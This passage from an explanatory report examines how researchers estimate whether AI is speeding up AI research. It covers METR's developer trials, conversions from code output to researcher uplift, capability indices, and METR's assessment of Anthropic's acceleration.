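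The trial can't tell us whether AI speeds up research at Anthropic or OpenAI today, though it was one of the best studies of its time. It covered only 16 people, none of them chosen for working on AI, and an average can hide large gains by a few people. The models have also improved since then. By METR's measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and a year later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take about 12 hours. The trial's lasting result is the gap of nearly 40 percentage points between what developers believed and what METR measured. Because of that gap, METR distrusts surveys that nobody has checked against timed work.

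### Why the next trial became unreliable

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with some of the original developers and many new ones. The original developers now took about 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new developers took about 4% less (15% less to 9% more). These results suggest an improvement since early 2025, but METR concluded that they probably understate it.

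Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. A cut in pay to $50 an hour may have led more to refuse. Others joined but held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR they had done this. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the method is now unreliable for measuring acceleration, though METR believes recent models do speed developers up materially.

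Withholding tasks from a trial can hide a large speedup. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. AI cuts five of them from four hours each to one, and makes no difference to the other five, which take two hours each. AI therefore halves the total time, from 30 hours to 15. But if the developer keeps the first five out of the trial, METR sees only tasks that take two hours either way and measures no effect.

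Developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which created another problem. A developer who runs three agents on three tasks might finish all of them in two hours. If each task would have taken two hours without AI, the time per task hasn't changed, but the developer has done three times as much. To measure that gain, METR would have to randomize whole days or weeks and count everything the developer finished.

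An AI company could avoid some of these difficulties with its own staff. It could assign tasks before anyone knew whether AI would be allowed, which would prevent people from withholding the best ones. Or it could randomly give some teams the newest model and others the previous one. Researchers would object less to using an older model than to using none, and the company would learn how much each new generation adds. Multiplying the gains from several generations would give a rough estimate of the total gain, although the errors would also compound.

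### What METR has measured since

METR has been looking for methods that don't require anyone to work without AI. In February 2026 it published an exploratory analysis of more than 5,000 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. An AI model estimated how long a person would have needed to do the work in each transcript, and METR compared this with the time its staff had spent. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold, depending on the person, and were largest for someone who ran several agents at once.

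These figures cover only work people chose to give Claude, so they are closer to an upper limit on overall uplift than to an average. A person who works 13 times as fast on a quarter of the job and no faster on the rest finishes the whole job only 1.3 times as fast. Some of the transcripts also probably record work that nobody would have done by hand, a problem that also affects Anthropic's 800 fixes. Still, a company could apply the method to all its staff every month at little cost, and check the AI's time estimates by having people do a few of the tasks without help.

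In July, METR (2026) proposed an "expenditure horizon", which summarizes how good an agent is at an optimization problem. Researchers can apply it to existing tests of AI research skill, and METR also used it to examine what agents had contributed to NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. Public competitions like this are easier to check than internal reports because anyone can see the earlier human records and rerun the winning code. But they cover well-defined problems with a clear score, which are the kind agents already do best on.

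The same note distinguishes evidence about AI's contribution to research from evidence about what the research produces, such as faster growth in test scores. METR turned to the second kind in its November assessment of Anthropic. That approach doesn't require anyone to work without AI, but researchers can measure the gains only after they appear in a new model, and must then separate AI's contribution from that of the company's staff and growing supply of compute.

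## Converting more code into faster research

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as they had before coding agents, but that doesn't mean the company's models were improving eight times as fast. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, research needs chips as well as people, and models also improve because companies train them with more compute. Each of these facts reduces the effect of the extra code on the pace of model improvement, and we can estimate by how much.

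### From code to researcher uplift

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out the first conversion in July 2026 in a note titled *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*. Kwa treats research output as the product of code and everything else that researchers do, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If code output rises by a factor of M and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of M^β. Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked, which gives

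researcher uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

An uplift of 2.8 means AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything 2.8 times as fast. That helps more than having 2.8 times as many researchers, since a larger team has to divide up the work and coordinate.

The result depends heavily on β. The same eightfold rise would give an uplift of 2 if researchers had spent a third of their time coding, and 4.3 if they had spent 70%.

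It depends much less on whether extra code can take the place of other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 1 in the formula above. When σ is below 1, code and other work are complements, and more of one is of little use without more of the other. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes. Two rows from Kwa's results show what an eightfold rise in code would imply in each case:

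| Code and other work are | AI's speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements (σ = 0.5) | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| Substitutes (σ = 2) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If coding and researchers' other work are complements, researchers soon have all the code they can use, so they cut coding from 50% of their time to 17%. To produce eight times as much code, they would then need AI to make coding about 23 times as fast (23.3 × 17 ÷ 50 ≈ 8). If the two are substitutes, researchers raise coding to 83% of their time, and a speed-up of 4.8 times is enough (4.8 × 83 ÷ 50 ≈ 8). The research uplift is nearly the same in both cases, because the extra code is worth much less in the case where AI speeds up coding more.

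This agreement is partly luck, because the two effects cancel almost exactly when code output has risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If code output rose 20-fold, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.4 for complements and 6.0 for substitutes. Anthropic's code output is still growing, so the shortcut will become less reliable. The company could replace it by recording how its researchers divide their time, since 17% and 83% are easy to tell apart.

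The eightfold rise in code also rules out the most pessimistic case, in which every piece of other work needs a fixed amount of code. In that case, even if coding took no time, researchers could at most double their other work by spending all their hours on it, so they would need at most twice as much code.

All of this assumes that researchers spend their time where it helps research most. Kwa admits this is doubtful, partly because writing code with AI is often more fun than it used to be.

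### Wordy, routine and low-value code

The calculation also treats a line of code in 2026 as equal to a line from before AI. Kwa checked this against METR's 2025 trial with open-source developers. The ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when using AI. Kwa's central estimate, described in the note as "sketchy", is 1.83. If Anthropic's code has become wordier by that factor, the real increase in output is 8 ÷ 1.83 ≈ 4.4, and the uplift is 4.4^0.5 ≈ 2.1. The low and high ends of the range give uplifts of 2.6 and 1.8, respectively.

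Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the count by much more than a factor of 2. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the baseline, and the newer models don't seem much wordier than the ones they replaced, so most of the later rise from 2.5 to 8 must have another cause. This argument is weaker if researchers have become too busy to read the code, because nobody would notice it getting longer. Anthropic could test this by having a model delete as many lines as it can from samples of old and new code without changing what the programs do.

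AI probably also helps more with routine code than with critical code, where a mistake could ruin a large experiment. In a fuller version of the model, Kwa assumes that AI's speed-up on critical code is only the cube root of its speed-up on routine code. Suppose researchers used to split their coding time equally between the two and now produce eight times as much code. Under this assumption, AI made routine code 22.6 times as fast to write and critical code 2.8 times as fast. Researchers would shift some time to critical code, ending up with about 12 times as much routine code and 4 times as much critical code. Since research needs both, the total would be worth about 6 times the old output, and the uplift would be 2.5 instead of the 2.8 in the simpler version.

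Kwa varied the routine share of coding time from 30% to 90% and got uplifts between 2.3 and 2.7. Including wordiness lowers the range to 1.8–2.1.

Low-value code is harder to correct for. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Kwa argues that such code must have some value. If AI writes it 25 times as fast as a person, an hour spent on it produces what would have taken 25 hours by hand. A researcher who chooses to spend that hour presumably values the result at least as much as an hour of handwritten core code. Low-value code that would take an hour to write by hand is therefore worth at least 4% as much as an hour of handwritten core code. This lower bound is very low, and it again assumes that people choose well.

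Kwa estimates an overall uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. Nate Rush found a twofold uplift plausible but thought Kwa was relying too much on a single metric. Rush pointed out that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic has only about 2.5 times as much real code. The uplift would then be about 1.6.

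Rush also questioned whose code the figure covers. Anthropic averages over everyone who has contributed code in the past 12 months, so salespeople who start coding with Claude would affect the average without doing any research.

One correction would raise the estimate instead, because Kwa assumes that AI helps only with coding. If AI also made the rest of the job just 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

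### From researcher uplift to faster progress

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggests this rule for converting uplift into faster research:

research speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in experiment compute)^0.45

The exponents add up to 1, so research would go three times as fast if researchers worked three times as fast and had three times the compute. If compute stays the same, only the labor term changes. An uplift of 2.8 then speeds up research by a factor of 2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8, and an uplift of 2.1 speeds it up by a factor of about 1.5.

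Greenblatt is unsure of the weights and considers a labor weight anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Across that range, an uplift of 2.8 makes research 1.4 to 2.1 times as fast.

Faster research still isn't the same as faster AI progress. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of progress to better methods and a third to larger training runs. If AI speeds up only the methods, then

progress speed-up = ⅔ × research speed-up + ⅓

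The table applies both steps to the different readings of Anthropic's eightfold figure.

| Assumption about the code | Real increase in code | Researcher uplift | Research speed-up | Progress speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every line is worth as much as before | 8 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| AI code is 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half has little value | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

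Anyone comparing these numbers with a company's threshold has to check which speed-up the threshold refers to. Kwa calculates that doubling the pace of research would take an uplift of about 3.5. Doubling AI progress would take about 5.3, because a third of progress comes from larger training runs, which faster research doesn't affect. As Greenblatt understands it, a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would require about 8.

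### Working backward from faster progress

Greenblatt's own guess for the uplift from Mythos Preview was about 1.55, well below Kwa's figure, which would make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before was therefore a surprise. Ajeya Cotra took that estimate as a starting point and asked how much uplift it would require:

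1. Better methods are only one source of progress, so if they alone caused the doubling, they must be improving more than twice as fast. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3 times, then widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.
2. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, the research speed-up is the square root of the uplift. The uplift must then be between 2² and 3², or roughly 4 to 9.
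3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so it takes more and more labor to keep up the new pace. After several months, the required uplift may be about 10.

The first step depends on how much of normal progress comes from better methods, which nobody knows well. If methods normally supply a share *a* of the growth in effective compute, and training compute keeps growing as before, then methods must improve 1 + 1/*a* times as fast to double the overall growth rate. That multiple is 2.5 if the share is two-thirds and 3 if it is one-half.

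Epoch AI warns that changing some of the statistical assumptions could shift estimates of progress in methods by nearly a factor of ten. Its own range for that progress is 2- to 50-fold a year. If training compute grows 3.5-fold a year, this range implies that methods would have to improve 2.3 to 3.8 times as fast. Squaring those multiples gives an uplift of between 5 and 15, without allowing for easy ideas running out.

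For the third step, Whitfill and colleagues cite estimates for OpenAI which imply that once methods are twice as good, improving them by another 1% takes about twice as much research input. If labor has a weight of one-half and compute is fixed, doubling the input takes about four times as much labor. Methods that are 30% better than they would have been at the old pace would raise the required labor by about 70%, so a required uplift of 6 would become 10.

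Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models, and Cotra finds it surprising how well this matches her range. But the match is weaker evidence than it seems, because her range includes almost any large number. If staff overestimate by a factor of 1.5, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did, the actual uplift would be about 8, which is also within the range.

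METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that gives some idea of how quickly uplift can grow. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. Gains of that size between models make it easier to believe that staff estimates could rise from 4 in March to 12 in the autumn. However, the task had a clear score, which favors AI. The pilot also compared the two models only with each other, so it doesn't show how much faster either one is than working without AI.

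Several assumptions separate Cotra's 10 from Kwa's 2.8. The choice of weights matters little, since using Greenblatt's weights would change Cotra's range from 4–9 to about 3.5–7.4. The dates matter more, because Kwa used code from the second quarter and Cotra was writing about the autumn, when staff had better models.

The largest difference is in how much AI helps outside coding, which Kwa sets to zero. If AI multiplied code output by eight, it would also have to double the output of the other half of the job to reach an uplift of 4. To reach an uplift of 10, it would have to multiply that other output by about 12, a larger gain than in coding. Such a gain is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in April that the acceleration was concentrated in engineering and not in research judgment. Even if code output had reached 20 times the baseline by autumn, an uplift of 10 would require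 a fivefold gain in the rest of the job.

Cotra also assumes that experiment compute grew no faster than before. If Anthropic increased it above its old trend by the same factor as labor, the calculation would not need the squaring step, and an uplift of 2 to 3 would have been enough to start the doubling. Cotra's calculation would then agree with Kwa's, so the two differ largely because of experiment compute.

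### How far scarce compute limits extra labor

For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, interviewers asked AI researchers what would happen if cognitive labor became abundant. Most named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute, so more labor would not speed things up enormously.

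Whitfill and colleagues leave labor out of their main model but add human researchers in an appendix, giving labor a weight of about 0.67 based on the OpenAI estimates. Halving the growth of compute then slows the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete by about 45%, instead of 50%. The change is small partly because OpenAI's staff grows only about 1.6-fold a year, so it is weaker evidence for a compute bottleneck than it appears. Labor from AI could grow much faster. With the same weight, an uplift of 2.8 would double the pace of research, a larger effect than Greenblatt's weights give.

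Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers limited compute a major obstacle but concludes that AI able to fully automate its own development could produce dramatically better AI within months, even if computing power stayed fixed. Past growth in compute gives some support to the view that labor matters. Computing power at the leading companies has multiplied by 3 to 4 each year, so if their staff grew as fast as OpenAI's, each researcher has more than ten times as much compute as four years ago. If research needed labor and compute in fixed proportions, and compute wasn't already plentiful then, labor should now be the scarce input.

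The counterargument is that experiments have also grown larger. Small experiments can miss improvements that, like the modern Transformer, help most in large training runs, so ten times the compute may not allow ten times as many useful tests.

The disagreement matters more as uplift grows. The table compares Greenblatt's rule with a version that has the same weights but treats labor and compute as complements (σ = 0.5). Both hold experiment compute fixed.

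| Researcher uplift | Research speed-up, Greenblatt's rule | Research speed-up, complements |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.2 |

The two versions differ greatly at Cotra's uplift, but at Kwa's they are too close for any current data to separate. Under Greenblatt's split, research must become 2.5 times as fast for AI progress to double. If labor and compute are complements to this degree, even unlimited labor could not speed up research that much without more compute. So if METR's estimate is right and better methods caused the doubling, either labor and compute are easier to substitute for each other than this or Anthropic gave its researchers a lot more compute.

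According to Lorica, METR saw no clear obstacle that would keep Anthropic's progress from speeding up further in the coming year. This is the most recent evidence from inside a company, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how much spare compute METR assumed.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to add compute. If AI lets researchers test twice as many ideas, chips to run the tests become more valuable, and the company should give research more of them. When labor and compute both rise by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45% under Greenblatt's weights. METR had credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration, and 55% of that is 44%, so Tadepalli puts AI's share at under half.

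The argument is weaker if extra compute was hard to get. Anthropic was already paying a premium for short-term capacity in the third quarter, and any chips it moved to research could no longer serve customers. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, AI's share would return to 80% only if the cost of extra compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. The summary also quotes an Anthropic researcher who was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", which suggests that compute was valuable but not that the company had supplied enough of it.

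Tadepalli's split also doesn't show which feedback loop produced the gain. If Anthropic moved chips to research because AI had produced more ideas worth testing, the research-labor loop caused the move, even though the chips contributed part of the gain. If higher sales paid for the chips, some of the gain came from the revenue loop.

To judge whether the uplift behind a doubling is closer to 3 or to 10, outsiders would need to know how much compute Anthropic had in total and how much it allocated to experiments, in each period going back to before the acceleration.

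## Testing whether AI progress has sped up and why

Estimates of the uplift behind a doubling in the pace of AI progress matter only if the pace has doubled. To check, observers need a scale for comparing models from different years and a way to tell a steeper trend from one unusually good release.

### How a capabilities index works

A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them. A capabilities index links many benchmarks by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every question together. The technique, called item response theory, comes from the design of exams for people. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula it used to build an index of mathematical ability:

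chance of a correct answer = σ(a × (θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If a is 1 and b is 0, a model with an ability of 0 has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance. On a harder question, with b at 2, their chances are 12% and 27%. Software searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the published results. Two models that never took the same test can still be placed on one scale, because other models took both tests.

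Epoch AI's scale has arbitrary units, chosen so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. "Twice as fast" means twice as many points a year.

Whether progress is accelerating can depend on the scale. METR's time horizon is the time people need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If the horizon doubles every four months, its graph in hours gets steeper, but the graph of its logarithm is a straight line. Analysts therefore choose a scale on which past progress was roughly a straight line and look for a bend.

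### Telling a steeper line from a single jump

The simplest test fits one line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it. Dividing the later slope by the earlier one gives a slope ratio, which is above 1 if progress has sped up. Anthropic ran this test on its own index, the AECI, for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on that model's system card, gives these results for two choices of where to put the bend:

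| Bend placed at | Earlier slope, points a year | Later slope, points a year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the bend one model later more than doubles the ratio. Opus 4.6 came out only about two months before Mythos Preview, so the slope of 67.4 depends almost entirely on one strong release.

A one-time jump can also look like a lasting speedup. Suppose an index rises 15 points a year, one model adds an extra 6 points, and progress then returns to 15 points a year. An analyst who fits two lines that meet at the jump, using a year of later models, will measure a new slope of 24 points a year, 1.6 times the old one. With two years of later models, the ratio falls to 1.3, and it keeps falling as more models come out. If the slope had really changed, the ratio would stay up, but an analyst can't tell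 the two cases apart in the first few months.

Epoch AI used a test that doesn't require anyone to pick the bend by hand. Its researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date, to the scores up to a cutoff date. They used each curve to predict later scores, then moved the cutoff forward by one model and repeated the process. The best curve had the smallest errors over the six months after the cutoff. This method favors curves that predict well over curves that bend enough to pass near every past point.

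More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. To account for this, the researchers repeated the analysis using daily values interpolated between record-setting models, and their main conclusions held.

### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI published its results in April 2026. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four measures:

| Measure | Did it speed up? |
|---|---|
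| Epoch Capabilities Index | Yes |
| METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale | Yes |
| An index of several mathematics benchmarks | Yes |
| An index based on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning coding test | No; a single straight line fitted best |

For the three that sped up, two lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering, mostly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. These models started from a higher level and improved 2 to 3 times as fast as the others. On the ECI, Epoch AI measured gains of 14 points a year for the best models since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

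The WeirdML result fits this account. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. But the series includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a change. The three measures that sped up agree with one another partly because they all rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

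AI research labor is a poor explanation for a break in 2024. Anthropic had not yet released its first coding agent, and the engineers in Google's 2024 trial saved only 21% of their time on a coding task. If coding was half their job, then by Kwa's and Greenblatt's conversions that saving would make progress about 4% faster, far short of a doubling. AI help with coding should also have sped up progress in both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

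The episode shows that a new training method can double the slope of an index with hardly any help from AI. Anyone who finds a later break has to consider whether another new method caused it, or a different company adopting the same method late.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic concerns a later break, in October 2025. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment. Anthropic gave METR free AI use for the work.

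Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is the AECI:

| Analysis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5–2.8 |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
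| Rates that would not have surprised METR | About 1.3 to about 3 |

The confidence interval stays well above 1, but Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumptions about how difficulty is spread across tasks, and METR said most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. On the published scores alone, a doubling is a reasonable estimate, but it is hard to rule out a speed-up too small to matter much.

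METR offered two explanations for why its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later rise look too steep and favor the 1.4 estimate. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the combined trend a worse guide to real progress and favor 1.9.

METR also relied on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Bot Mutiny says this evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the argument.

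METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. The evaluators acknowledged a more general incentive to be gentle, because criticizing a company's redactions could lead the company to deny them access next time.

### What else could have caused it

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. With the lower estimate of 1.4 times as fast, the same share means AI alone makes progress about 1.3 times as fast.

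The 80% figure is a judgment, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it. The table lists the main rival explanations and a test for each.

| Possible cause | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Larger training runs | Compare each model's training compute with the old trend |
| More staff | Compare the number of researchers with the old trend |
| More inference spending | Score old and new models with the same budget per task |
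| Benchmark tuning | Use new or private tests that developers could not have trained for |
| Catching up with rivals | See whether the best models in the whole industry also improved faster |
| Revenue that bought more compute | Follow spending on experiments and internal agents, and compare its timing with sales |

Faster growth in training compute is the only one of these explanations that METR confidently ruled out. METR had Anthropic's internal figures, but outsiders can't confirm the conclusion from the company's accounts, which don't list training compute separately. Compute could still have contributed as much to progress as before, with Anthropic's training runs growing at their usual pace.

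Some readers suspected that model size jumped with Mythos. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) had an AI model refit METR's graph with a jump at Mythos Preview and a new slope after it. The new slope was still 1.63 times the old one. Delaying the change of slope by ten weeks, to give Anthropic's researchers time to benefit from the model, raised the ratio to 1.69. A jump therefore explains some of the measured acceleration, but probably not all of it. dprkay found the compute finding hard to reconcile with how far Mythos Preview outperformed Opus 4.7. Both could be true if Mythos Preview was on the normal compute trend and Opus 4.7 was well below it.

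Hiring is harder to dismiss. One Anthropic researcher told METR it was probably the biggest factor, and dprkay counts two mentions of it among the 11 researchers METR quotes. But its likely effect is modest. If the number of researchers at Anthropic used to grow 1.5-fold a year and doubled in the past year, the company would now have a third more researchers than on the old trend. Under Greenblatt's weights, that would make progress about 11% faster, even if enlarging the team helps as much as speeding everyone up by the same factor. Hiring alone would have to multiply the team more than fivefold to double the pace of progress.

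Higher inference spending and benchmark tuning can both make models seem to have improved more than they have. A model that works ten times as long on each question may score higher, but customers get that improvement only if they pay for the extra work. Epoch AI couldn't fully separate this effect from better training, because companies began spending more on inference, used more reinforcement learning and introduced reasoning models within a few months of one another. Comparing models at equal cost per task would also help with the later break.

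The most serious skeptical argument is that Anthropic's acceleration repeated one OpenAI had a year earlier. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist responded to METR by looking at each developer separately. The industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI, with no matching change at Anthropic. Anthropic's rate of improvement then roughly doubled in late 2025, which is also visible in public ECI scores. If coding agents had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace once, so large-scale reinforcement learning could explain both accelerations.

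METR partly agrees, since it thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher named a favored non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted. The disagreement is about what kept progress fast in 2026. If the speed-up was 1.9 all year and AI's share of the extra 0.9 rose from, say, a third to 80%, then the contribution of everything else must have shrunk from 0.6 to 0.2 while AI's grew from 0.3 to 0.7.

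That is less contrived than it sounds, because gains from reinforcement learning are largest while a company is rapidly increasing what it spends on it, and dprkay suspects that reinforcement learning's share of training compute is now too high to double again. A simpler possibility is that progress sped up in stages. dprkay guesses that it ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently. The next year of scores should help to decide between reinforcement learning and growing help from AI as the cause, because the slope should hold steady or fall if the cause was a late increase in reinforcement learning, and rise if it was growing help from AI.

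The interviews give some direct support to the AI explanation. One researcher said that coding an idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened, and that people now try far more ideas with AI's help. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that extra research labor produced most of the speed-up, though some came from progress getting easier, as with reinforcement learning. Davidson thinks this counts against the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, because growth in labor sped up while growth in compute did not.

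That inference holds only if total research compute stayed on trend, but METR's firm conclusion is about training compute. Sales may have paid for many more experiments, but Anthropic hasn't published how much compute its experiments used. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway. So the revenue loop could explain some of what METR credits to AI research labor.

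### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has its own definition of dramatic acceleration in the safety policy that took effect in July 2026. Cotra explains that progress must be twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, or Anthropic must expect it to be. AI must also be a plausible cause of the acceleration.

This baseline differs from METR's. If Anthropic averaged 15 points a year before October 2025 but once sustained 18, a current pace of 29 would be 1.9 times the average but only 1.6 times the fastest rate. Cotra still read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

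In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher but considered a speed-up above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements, so the public wording sounded more certain than the evidence allowed. METR thinks the speed-up from the models of mid-July may already have exceeded a factor of 2.

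Anthropic warned investors that it might meet the threshold imminently, and soon afterward, on November 10, told them that it had, "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic says it doesn't consider this model to have met the threshold, though it is uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the card is about one model, while the filing is about the direction of the company's research.

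The November 10 statement is a forecast, so outsiders can't count it as a second measurement that confirms METR's. It is still some evidence, because Anthropic can see everything it redacted. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the safety policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

### Forecasts and other objections

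A doubling was well above some informed forecasts. Greenblatt, for example, had forecast 1.15 to 1.3 for this year. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration either. Mowshowitz was less surprised because Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier, in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

The public data don't clearly refute Greenblatt. His forecast lies below the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 but overlaps the range of 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said a rate of 1.3 would not have surprised it. People who changed their minds about the pace of AI research were mostly trusting METR's reading of evidence they could not see. That may be reasonable, given how much access METR had, but it doesn't show that the acceleration can be detected from outside.

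Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmark trends don't describe real work. Naam compares the length of the tasks that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with estimates that convert ECI scores into METR time horizons. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, the ratios are 111 and 114.

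These ratios measure how capable AI is but are weak evidence of whether it is improving faster. If real tasks were always 33 times harder than benchmark tasks of the same length, both horizons would still double at the same rate. Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted is more relevant to acceleration. Four months is a short record, and the figure could understate progress if staff gave the agents harder tasks as the models improved. But if the gap keeps widening on comparable tasks, a steeper capabilities index will be poor evidence that AI is getting better at research.

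### Saturated tests

Benchmarks get less informative as models approach a perfect score. On 200 questions like the easy one described earlier, with a difficulty of 0, a model with an ability of 0 gets about 100 wrong and a model with an ability of 1 gets about 54 wrong, so one test clearly separates them. Models with abilities of 4 and 5 get about 3.6 and 1.3 wrong. The difference in ability is the same, but it amounts to only two or three questions, which luck or a few errors in the answer key can hide.

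When most benchmarks are too easy for the best models, a few hard ones determine those models' positions on the index. According to the notes on Mythos Preview's system card, most of the benchmarks in the AECI were below the model's level, which widened the uncertainty in its score. An analyst must then assume more about how difficulty is distributed, and those assumptions moved METR's estimate from 1.1 to 2.9. The test is therefore least reliable for the most recent models, where a research-labor loop should be strongest.

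METR responded by making harder tests. On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update includes more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

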